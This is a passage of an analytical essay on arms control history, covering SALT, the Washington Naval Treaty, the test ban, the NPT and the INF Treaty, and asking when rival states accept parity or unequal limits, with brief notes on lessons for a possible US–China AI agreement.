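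According to the official commentary reprinted in Aerospace Corporation (2021), negotiators froze existing levels because the two forces were too different for equal ceilings. The commentary describes the agreement as a holding action. Each side could call the result fair by counting the weapons in which it led. The two governments thus settled what would count as parity while bargaining.

Nixon gave up less than the table suggests. According to the briefing notes, the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so without the agreement the Soviet lead would have grown beyond 564 silos. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts, and the Pentagon's support came with new missile, submarine and bomber programmes that the Interim Agreement allowed.

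American politicians were less willing to accept more warheads as compensation for fewer launchers. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution in September 1972 (*Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement*, 1973). The resolution included an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to ensure that no future treaty limited the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. After that, US negotiators could hardly agree to lower limits for the United States again, even if those limits left out an American advantage.

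Counting launchers also ignored missile size. During the talks, US negotiators proposed counting any missile over 79 cubic metres as heavy, but the Soviet delegation refused. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing one of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was more than 60% larger, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). Heritage was campaigning against the next treaty at the time, but it was right that putting a larger missile in the same silo left the launcher count unchanged.

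### Equal ceilings from 1974 to 1991

The next round started from the principle of equal numbers, and the two sides argued about which weapons to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American aircraft based near Soviet territory, and the Americans refused. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

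These ceilings were equal but allowed much further competition. The Soviet Union would have had to retire only a small part of its force to get down to 2,400. Neither side yet had 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy them, so the second ceiling left it room to catch up. The Soviet Union also gave up its demand to count American aircraft in Europe.

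Turning the Vladivostok framework into a treaty took another four and a half years, largely because the parties could not agree on how to treat American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they would observe its terms as long as the other did. Reagan, who had accused Moscow of violations, abandoned the limits in May 1986.

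START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, also set equal ceilings. Each superpower then had a little over 10,000 long-range warheads by the treaty's method of counting, so equal ceilings required similar cuts from both. The counting method was a compromise. It counted a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many it could hold, which favoured the United States because it had the larger bomber force. The treaty also made the Soviet Union halve its heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, although the United States had none of that class.

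The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in warheads when they signed START I in 1991, but the Soviet economy was failing, and the Soviet Union broke up within five months of the signing. The negotiators cared about parity in the weapons they were limiting, not in overall power.

### When stronger states in Europe gave up an advantage

There are few nuclear treaties, so a larger set of agreements on other weapons is useful. Bonin (2015), in *Balance of Force, Balance of Mind*, a dissertation on nuclear rivals, argues that political science lacks a strong theory of why enemies accept mutual limits. In a chapter of Lippert's Leiden University dissertation, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), Lippert and Jordan Becker test a theory of when the stronger side will accept a loss of relative power. The chapter covers 29 European agreements between rivals from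 1919 to 2015, including naval treaties, demilitarised zones, peace settlements and ceasefires. It leaves out purely nuclear agreements but includes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also banned missiles with conventional warheads.

For each agreement, Lippert codes whether the stronger side expected a stable international order, whether it saw the military balance as dangerously unstable, and whether it lacked the resources to maintain its advantage. He starts from a general rating of each period, such as "optimistic" for 1919 to 1932, and changes it where he finds that regional conditions differed. If the agreement set numbers, he codes the result by comparing the ratio of forces before and after it. For other agreements, he uses an index of national military capabilities where the balance was in doubt.

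The stronger side lost some or all of its advantage in only seven of the 29 agreements. In three of those it accepted parity: Britain with the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty, the Soviet Union in the 1987 missile treaty, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None of the 29 agreements left the stronger side weaker than its rival.

Lippert expected the stronger side to give ground if it was short of resources and also either saw the balance as unstable or felt secure about the wider world. His predictions were right in 23 cases. Counting each condition separately across his list of cases gives a different picture of which one did the work:

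| Situation of the stronger side | Agreements | Stronger side lost ground |
|---|---|---|
| Short of resources | 9 | 5 |
| Not short of resources | 20 | 2 |
| Saw the balance as dangerously unstable | 5 | 5 |
| Did not see the balance as dangerously unstable | 24 | 2 |
| Expected a stable international order | 21 | 4 |
| Did not expect a stable international order | 8 | 3 |

Lippert treats a shortage of resources as the primary condition. But a prediction based only on whether the stronger side thought the balance was dangerous would have been right in 27 of 29 cases, better than his combination of three conditions. Expecting a stable order seems to have a slight correlation opposite to the one he predicts, though eight cases are too few to conclude much.

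Lippert's coding warrants caution because he knew the outcomes when he judged what governments had feared, and some of his judgements are hard to follow. He codes the 1998 Belfast Agreement as a case of a dangerously unstable balance, but he also says Britain could reduce its forces in Northern Ireland because it did not fear the Irish army. Without that case, the danger condition still accounts for four of the remaining six losses, but four cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

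The two exceptions among agreements without a dangerous balance came in 1922, when Soviet Russia accepted the same restrictions as Finland in a border zone, and in 2008, when Russia agreed to pull back from positions it had taken in Georgia. Lippert suggests that the Finnish zone hardly affected Russia's overall strength and says that the Georgian decision needs more research. He also failed to predict the Anglo-German naval deal of 1935, in which Britain allowed Germany to expand its navy from 14% of British tonnage to 35%. Britain gave up much of its lead but was still far from parity, with a navy nearly three times as strong as Germany's.

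These results count against the idea that rivals must be equal before they sign anything. They also show that an agreement can create parity. Under the 1990 treaty, the Warsaw Pact destroyed or withdrew far more equipment than NATO. In years of earlier talks, Moscow had insisted on equal reductions, which would have kept its advantage. However, the list includes terms that victors imposed on defeated states. It also contains only agreements that governments reached, so it can't show how often a wide gap led to no agreement, which is the problem Fearon pointed out in studies of successful treaties.

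### How much parity explains

Some nuclear agreements also came before parity. The Partial Test Ban of 1963 is the main example, although War on the Rocks argues that the Soviet Union signed only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing. That argument makes the parity explanation hard to refute, because historians can usually find something in which two signatories were equal. Pilat gives a better answer in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*. He describes the US–Soviet agreements of the 1960s as peripheral to the nuclear balance and says that Moscow accepted limits on its central forces only in the SALT agreements, where securing parity was one of its main aims. Parity could therefore matter for caps on the most important weapons but hardly at all for a ban on atmospheric tests.

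The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* criticises people who start from a successful treaty, find military spending some years earlier, and conclude that the spending produced the treaty. People could make the same mistake with parity. The evidence here guards against it because US analysts predicted Soviet equality in missiles before Moscow agreed to talks, and Nixon wrote, before he signed anything, that the gap had closed.

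When the United States and the Soviet Union became roughly equal depended on which weapons were counted. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to catch up in explosive power by 1969, in land-based missiles by 1970 and possibly in missile submarines by the mid-1970s. The two sides did not have similar numbers of long-range warheads until the 1980s. Someone who knew in 1965 that rivals sign treaties when they are roughly equal, but not which weapons they would count, could have predicted a treaty at any point in a span of about 15 years.

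Parity also lasted for long periods without producing a treaty. Between SALT II in 1979 and the missile treaty of 1987, the superpowers signed no new limits on their nuclear forces, although their arsenals were closer to equal than ever before. They still disagreed about a lot, and Soviet negotiators broke off the talks in late 1983, after the first new American missiles arrived in Europe.

Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2021) show that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage. In 1972 the United States was losing ground in launchers and gaining in warheads. It may have signed because it expected to do worse in launchers later, in which case the trend mattered as much as the balance at the time. Cameron (2025) also questions the standard view that both governments were pursuing a stable balance, and his earlier essay gives more weight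 to Nixon's need for a diplomatic success. Parity may still have been a cause, but its effect is hard to isolate because the gap closed only once, and satellites, missile defences and the Vietnam War were also changing the governments' incentives in the same years.

The strongest evidence that rivals waited for parity comes from comparing 1964 and 1972. American presidents proposed a freeze on launchers in both cases. The Soviet Union rejected it in 1964, when it would have been left far behind, and accepted in 1972, when it would be ahead in the weapons that the freeze counted. From 1946 to 1991 it never signed a numerical cap on its main nuclear forces that left it behind on the agreement's own measure. The United States accepted such a cap once, in 1972, when it had large leads in weapons that the agreement did not count. Congress then asked for equal numbers in future agreements.

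Parity was thus not necessary for arms control in general, but it was probably close to necessary for numerical limits on the superpowers' main nuclear forces. The side that was behind could expect to catch up, so it had no reason to make its inferiority permanent. If the side that is ahead thinks its advantage is dangerous or too expensive, it can remove that obstacle by cutting more than its rival, as Moscow did in 1987 and 1990. The weaker side can also accept a lower limit in return for concessions elsewhere, as Japan did with its battleship quota in 1922.

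## When did leaders accept limits while still ahead?

The Soviet Union would not accept a cap on its main nuclear forces that left it behind, but other states have signed limits that ranked them second or lower. The obvious explanation for why the leader signed is that it wanted to lock in its advantage. If so, the leader should have expected its lead to shrink without an agreement, and the agreement should have preserved the ranking for some time. The states behind it also needed a reason to sign, such as a payment, a threat or a belief that they could not catch up.

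### The naval ratio of 1922

In 1921 Britain had the strongest navy, but the United States had the greater capacity to build a new one. American output had overtaken that of the whole British Empire in 1916, according to the historian Adam Tooze, quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. That year Congress approved a large programme of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then ranked navies. Japan planned sixteen modern capital ships in response.

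On 12 November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building at once. He named the ships that each would scrap. Five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US ceiling |
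|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The first three figures give the 5:5:3 ratio the treaty is known for. They were ceilings for the replacement of old ships, and Britain started above its own, with 580,450 tons of capital ships against 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. Under the treaty, Britain's 16% lead over the United States would shrink to zero as old ships were replaced. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers or submarines.

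American leaders believed their country could win a naval race but doubted that Congress would pay for one, so they gave up a building programme that could have put it first. President Harding had wanted to finish the ships, but an overwhelming vote in Congress, where Senator William Borah led the opposition to naval spending, pushed him into calling the conference. Harding privately told a journalist that if the other powers refused limits, the United States would race them. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, expected them to refuse and to take the blame. The agreement secured a naval rank that the United States might have lost if Congress had refused to fund the ships.

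Britain fits the lock-in explanation better, although it locked in equality rather than a lead. British ministers feared that the American programme would outpace Britain's unless they accepted "overwhelming expenditure". Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and newspapers that usually supported the navy were demanding cuts. U.S. Navy historians point to public hostility to military spending in Britain, France and Italy. Prime Minister David Lloyd George had sworn never to let America dominate the seas, but he quickly approved a proposal that made the two navies equal.

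Japan's reasons for accepting less were mostly financial. Its naval budget had risen from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, while the economy was contracting. When the talks began, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States and 18% of its national income, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. A ratio of 60% was slightly better than Japan's existing position and far better than it could have expected after an arms race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a limit would also shrink the fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

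Japanese naval planners nevertheless wanted 70%. Katō gave way in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the western Pacific, which covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups. Hughes was willing to accept the freeze because he believed that Congress would never fund major bases on Guam or in the Philippines in peacetime. The freeze gave Japan dominance in its own waters.

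Hughes also knew how far Japan would retreat. Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking bureau in New York for the State and War Departments. According to the NSA's history *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, on 2 December 1921 his staff decoded a telegram that Tokyo had sent to its delegation four days earlier. Tokyo wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and America and authorised its delegates to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes held out, and Japan accepted about a week later. The NSA's later account, *The Black Chamber* (2021), says the decoded messages were of "mixed importance", since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but it agrees that they helped the Americans press Japan to its minimum.

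The codebreakers probably affected the treaty's terms more than whether the countries reached an agreement. The difference between 70% and 60% of the American ceiling was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The Japanese government had already decided that it would rather accept the lower ratio than quarrel. Without the decoded telegram, Hughes might have settled for a ratio between the two.

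The ranking lasted as long as the treaty did. When the powers met in London in 1930 to extend the limits to smaller warships, Japan's demand for a higher ratio took nearly two months to settle, according to Aberystwyth University. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936, so Japan left as early as it could. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, gave Japan's basic aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other signatories to give notice jointly, but none agreed.

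Ending the treaty did little for Japan's relative strength in battleships. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it had ten battleships to the Americans' seventeen, close to the old 60% ratio. But it had ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' seven. The treaty had also held Japan to 60% in carriers, which turned out to be the more important ships.

### The test ban of 1963

The idea that a ban on nuclear tests would preserve an American lead was at least five years old when the United States signed one. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of that year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes the panel's declassified report. Bethe later told the State Department that a long pause in testing would suit the United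 States, because its scientists understood how the weapons worked inside better than Soviet scientists did.

By April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, were disputing supporters' expectation that a ban on all nuclear tests would let the United States keep its technological superiority. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary McNamara, they argued that the Soviet Union was well ahead in very large bombs, having tested one of about 58 megatons, and that it could cheat with small underground explosions (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). That summer they judged that such a ban would harm national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate inspection.

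The treaty Kennedy signed exempted underground tests, which met much of this objection. The exemption came partly from a dispute about inspection. American negotiators first asked for up to 20 inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so the Soviet Union, which was behind, also had a reason to avoid a complete ban.

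The partial ban also suited the country that was ahead. American officials had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time. Kennedy assured senators in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other country and would keep using it. By then the Soviet Union had set off only two underground explosions. Cameron recounts that McNamara argued the treaty might even widen the American lead for this reason. According to a digest of press reports, Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*, he called US forces "manifestly superior", with more than 500 missiles and plans for 1,700 by 1966. In a speech preserved in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator noted that all but one of the witnesses believed the United States was ahead.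 The exception was Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb.

These statements come from officials who were trying to win votes, so they may overstate how much the lead mattered to Kennedy. His message also made a less self-interested argument, that tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance and that further atmospheric tests would help the Soviet Union and other states as well as the United States. He stressed that atmospheric tests let a new nuclear power develop weapons more cheaply and quickly than underground tests do.

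The United States made very few direct concessions to Moscow. Soviet negotiators wanted a non-aggression pact, but the American and British envoys offered only nominal support for the idea. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes an unwritten exchange over Germany. West Germany could not easily develop a bomb without atmospheric tests, which eased one of Moscow's main fears. In return, West Berlin would be safer. Khrushchev also hoped to isolate China, according to Averell Harriman, the American envoy. The superpowers' shared gain came largely from restraining other countries.

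France and China, which had the most advanced nuclear programs after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and China was close to testing its first. Both governments saw the treaty as hypocrisy by states that had already finished the tests they needed. China exploded a bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. India signed, then tested its first device underground in 1974, as the treaty allowed.

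The treaty did little to preserve the United States' lead over the Soviet Union. It moved testing underground, where the United States had more experience, and an essay in The New York Review of Books from around 1970 complained that weapons designers had perfected multiple warheads there. Those warheads gave the United States an advantage that offset its smaller number of launchers in 1972. But the treaty did not limit missile building, and the Soviet Union caught up in missiles within seven years.

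### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

By the mid-1960s American leaders expected the lead of the existing nuclear powers to shrink. In March 1963 Kennedy said 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. McNamara thought China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel could acquire them fairly soon, as well as West Germany. China's test in 1964 made the danger more concrete, because it showed that even a country the CIA had described as "near the margin of bare subsistence" could build a bomb. Cameron reports that a government committee then warned that American influence in Asia and the Middle East would wane if regional powers followed.

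The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. That promise set no dates and required no reductions, and Gibbons (2021) describes it as a watered-down response to demands for real disarmament.

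These concessions were smaller than they look. Cameron cites Dane Swango's finding that treaty membership affected access to nuclear technology less than most people assume. Members could keep trading with states outside the treaty, and Washington was reluctant to cut off important non-members such as Brazil. Matthew Harries, whom Cameron also cites, thinks that enough non-nuclear states valued the treaty's main security benefit, which was that their neighbours would not get the bomb either. He thinks the disarmament clause mostly helped governments show their citizens that they had not simply accepted inferiority.

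Allies of the United States received more substantial benefits. The American promise to defend them reduced their need for nuclear weapons of their own, and West Germany also gained a permanent seat in a new NATO group for nuclear planning. The Soviet Union stopped demanding an explicit ban on arrangements under which allied crews trained to deliver American nuclear weapons.

Promises were not enough for every state. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes. In the mid-1970s, for example, Washington put its alliance with South Korea at stake to stop it buying a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty worked only because the superpowers cooperated to coerce reluctant states, which they could do only because most other states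 complied willingly. They find that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies found a smaller effect.

Several of the states that mattered most stayed out at first:

| State | Position in 1968 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| France | Had tested in 1960 | Joined in 1992, keeping its weapons |
| China | Had tested in 1964 | Joined in 1992, keeping its weapons |
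| India | Had a nuclear programme but no bomb | Tested in 1974 and 1998; never joined |
| Pakistan | Had no bomb | Tested in 1998; never joined |
| Israel | Had a bomb or was close to one | Never joined or confirmed that it has weapons |
| South Africa | Had no bomb | Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 |
| Brazil | Had no bomb | Ran a secret programme, then joined in 1998 |

*Networked Nonproliferation*, a book about how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent, reports that states facing more severe threats were less likely to sign. India had fought China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, and no nuclear power had promised to defend it, so it had more to lose by signing than a country with no enemies nearby.

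Nine states now have nuclear weapons, four more than in 1968 and far fewer than Kennedy feared. His figure was a warning, not a careful forecast, and some states would have stopped on their own because bombs are expensive. Even so, the division between the original five nuclear states and everyone else has lasted more than half a century with few exceptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap the five's arsenals, so it did not preserve the ranking among them. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States, and The National Interest's essay describes about 300 new missile silos under construction in China.

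### Near rivals and distant ones

The non-proliferation and naval treaties both fixed an unequal ranking, but they restricted the lower-ranked states in different ways. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, distinguish agreements that deny states access to a technology from those that allow production but limit the quantity. In 1922 Japan already had a battle fleet and the shipyards to enlarge it, so the naval treaty stopped it from building ships that it knew how to build. Most of the states that signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968 agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, which they did not have and probably would never have made.

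A near rival loses more by signing than a distant one, which gives up only the option to compete later. The near rival will also notice the loss every year as its capacity grows. In the second section's model, a laggard with less than about a 6% chance of winning expects to lose money by racing, so a state in that position should need little or no payment to sign. This fits the record, in which the non-nuclear states that could have built bombs soon needed guarantees, pressure or exemption, while the rest signed largely to secure their neighbours' restraint.

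China and France illustrate this distinction. They rejected the 1963 treaty, which would have made their arsenals harder to develop, but eventually joined the 1968 treaty, which gave them a privileged status as nuclear powers.

Keeping out states that were far behind also seems to have required some agreement between the leaders. In a debate among historians published by ISSF, Leopoldo Nuti attributes the superpowers' cooperation against proliferation partly to the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of parity. Coe and Vaynman trace the cooperation to France's policy towards NATO and the split between Moscow and Beijing, while Nuti gives more weight to Soviet concern about a nuclear West Germany. If Nuti is right, the superpowers worked together to keep other states from getting the bomb partly because neither could still hope to dominate the other. An AI limit between the United States and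 China would be a deal between near rivals, so the naval treaty is the closer precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide to whether the two could keep other countries from training the most capable models.

### Laggards that refused or left

Critics of lock-in argue that a laggard will either refuse an unequal deal or leave once it is strong enough, so the leader gains only a short pause. The Soviet refusals of 1946 and 1964 support this argument, as do those of France and China in 1963 and India in 1968. Japan's withdrawal supports it most directly, because its notice cited the ratio as its grievance.

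Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes the broader charge that adversaries of the United States use treaties to restrain American programmes and ignore the terms when they become inconvenient. North Korea fits this description well. According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 after inspectors caught it hiding plutonium work, suspended the decision, and left in January 2003 after American officials confronted it about enriching uranium. Japan is a weaker example because, although some of its cruisers exceeded the naval treaty's 10,000-ton limit, it gave the full notice required to withdraw and did not begin the giant battleship *Yamato* until the limits had lapsed.

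Japan's government had also changed. In 1921 Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister that year, wanted to spend less on arms and cooperate with Britain and America. He was still opposing large naval budgets in February 1936, when rebel soldiers murdered him. Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, but for a decade politicians like Takahashi could overrule them. The ratio alone can't explain Japan's exit, because an earlier Japanese government had accepted the same inferior rank. But it did give the officers a grievance that many other Japanese could share.

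Defenders of unequal deals reply that payments and time limits can sustain them. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that do not know who will gain most from an agreement. They can sign for a limited period, learn how the gains are divided, and renegotiate. Koremenos (2019) later argued that under common conditions a fixed term makes a commitment credible. A fixed term also eases the problem Fearon identified, because a state has less reason to hold out over terms that will expire.

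A time limit on a treaty gives the states that are behind a way to hold the leader to its promises. In the 1960s the superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, but West Germany and Italy objected, and the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent, and the non-nuclear states used the decision to obtain promises, including a complete test ban by 1996. The five nuclear powers signed that ban on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force. Because the treaty was already permanent, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it expire.

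The naval treaty also had a fixed term and a concession to the weaker side, and it still collapsed. Its term kept the three navies out of a battleship race for more than thirteen years after it came into force, and its notice period gave the other signatories two years to prepare. The concession, a freeze on bases, made Japan safer but did nothing for officers who cared about Japan's rank. Once Japan left, it could use the naval position the freeze had given it without observing the limits it had accepted in return. A leader that offers a near rival security in exchange for limits may therefore strengthen a future competitor, whereas civilian technology or protection that the leader can withdraw gives the trailing party a continuing reason to stay.

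Even inducements of that kind can stop working. Gibbons found little evidence that Russia and China press the countries that buy their reactors to accept the strictest inspections, so a state that wants nuclear power can now choose a less demanding supplier. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that growing rivalry between the major powers is eroding the cooperation behind the treaty. After India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, the treaty's members could still jointly rebuke them two years later, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). An unequal agreement depends on the leaders continuing to enforce it together, and they may stop long before the laggards can catch up.

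## Does building more weapons bring the other side to the table?

When a rival refuses to sign, a government can build more weapons in the hope of changing its mind. American administrations from Nixon's to Reagan's asked Congress for new missiles and missile defences partly for this reason. They argued that starting or continuing a weapons programme would lead the Soviet Union to accept limits it had refused, or to accept them sooner.

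### Showing resolve and having something to trade

People who defend building more weapons to bring a rival to the table often conflate two claims. One is that a weapons programme shows resolve and so convinces the rival that it can't win the race and might as well settle. The other is that the programme is a bargaining chip, which the rival will make concessions to have cancelled. Amy Woolf, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, calls the two views "somewhat contradictory" in her article for the Arms Control Association, because the same weapon can't be both proof of a firm commitment and expendable.

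The two claims also make different predictions. If a weapon brings the rival to the table by showing resolve, the owner can keep it after the treaty, and any hint that the owner would trade it away weakens the effect. If it works as something to trade, the treaty should restrict it and the rival should give up something in return. In that case, the rival will make no offer if the owner seems too unwilling to give up the weapon. The rival will also make no offer if the owner is about to cancel it anyway, because the rival only has to wait.

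A government can partly escape this problem by threatening to deploy the weapon by a certain date unless the rival agrees to limits. For this to work, the rival must believe both that the government will deploy the weapon without a deal and that it will give the weapon up with one.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a plan to protect American missile and bomber bases with nuclear-tipped interceptors at up to 12 sites. It replaced a plan for a thin defence of cities against Chinese missiles, which had replaced a plan to defend the whole country. In August 1969 a Senate amendment to stop Safeguard failed by one vote, which Vice President Spiro Agnew cast. The next year the administration told Congress that it needed the system as a bargaining chip, and Congress funded it again.

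Soviet leaders changed their position on missile defence in the same period. In 1967 Kosygin had steered Johnson away from the subject. By the first round of talks in late 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was voicing concern that such defences were destabilising. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms control official, argues that the change was partly caused by American work on missile defence and on new multiple warheads that could overwhelm a Soviet defence.

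Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive suggest that Safeguard itself mattered less. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that an attacker could saturate or exhaust the system. That gave Soviet leaders a good reason to want limits whether or not the United States built Safeguard. They also knew how close the Senate had come to killing the programme, as Woolf points out, and may have discounted its value.

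In April 1970 the United States offered to limit each side's missile defenses to its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. Instead the Soviet delegation was interested, and it confirmed its position in August. Defense Secretary Laird worried that if this leaked, Congress would turn further against Safeguard, the American missile defense system.

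The administration pressed on with a system whose military value its own staff doubted. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. They still wanted to continue because the programme might influence Soviet negotiators. That August Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He said he insisted on them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because the sites put pressure on the Soviet Union.

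Safeguard did help the United States get a five-year freeze on launchers, because Moscow wanted limits on missile defences enough to accept the freeze alongside them. The United States gave up little in return. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office conceded that the full Safeguard system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances".

But the insistence on missile sites also led to a looser limit. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two sites, although Moscow had been ready to accept one each in 1970. The two governments cut the number to one in 1974, and the United States closed its only site after a brief period of operation because it was not worth the cost.

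Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, had helped get Safeguard through the Senate so that American negotiators could trade it. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, he opposed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. He feared that Congress would cut the rest of Safeguard once the first deal was signed and leave Moscow no reason to reduce its heavy missiles in a second. He was right about Congress, and the Soviet Union made no such reduction until the 1990s.

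### The missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach western Europe but not the continental United States. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. Its European members doubted that an American president would respond to an attack on them by firing long-range missiles at the Soviet Union, because the Soviets could then destroy American cities.

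On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers took a dual-track decision. The United States would place almost 600 missiles in Europe from 1983. Some were Pershing IIs, which are fast ballistic missiles, and the rest were ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. In the meantime, the United States would offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides.

This was close to a conditional threat, but NATO also said that it needed newer missiles even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20. Few people expected Moscow to scrap the SS-20 altogether. It was only in November 1981 that Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles.

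Moscow at first refused to talk but relented within a year. Early on, it proposed a freeze that would have kept the SS-20s already in place and cancelled the American missiles. In the summer of 1982 Nitze, by then the chief American negotiator, went for a walk outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and suggested giving up the Pershing II and limiting cruise missiles in return for deep cuts in SS-20s. Nitze had exceeded his authority, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a later chapter of the same biography, and neither government took up the idea. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of these talks and the parallel talks on long-range weapons.

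The prospect of deployment thus brought the Soviet Union to the table, and deployment itself drove it away for more than a year. Talks resumed in March 1985, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, list what each side had destroyed by May 1991:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
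| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s) | 169 (older Pershings) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which gave up all the missiles it had used as a bargaining chip. Together these were only 3 to 4% of the world's nuclear weapons at the time, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. To gain this leverage, NATO governments faced years of mass protest at home and lost more than a year of negotiation on long-range weapons.

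### How much was Gorbachev's doing?

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and Woolf credits the treaty at least as much to his change of policy as to the American missiles. Cooper replies that the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, had already agreed in January to resume talks. American officials whom Cooper interviewed remembered the Soviet side returning with a new sense of purpose, and one of them called the missile deployments "absolutely essential".

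Such officials have an interest in crediting their own work, and former Soviet leaders had an equal interest in saying the opposite. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-time Soviet ambassador to the United States, all denied that American military might had intimidated them. Records from the time are better evidence than either side's memories.

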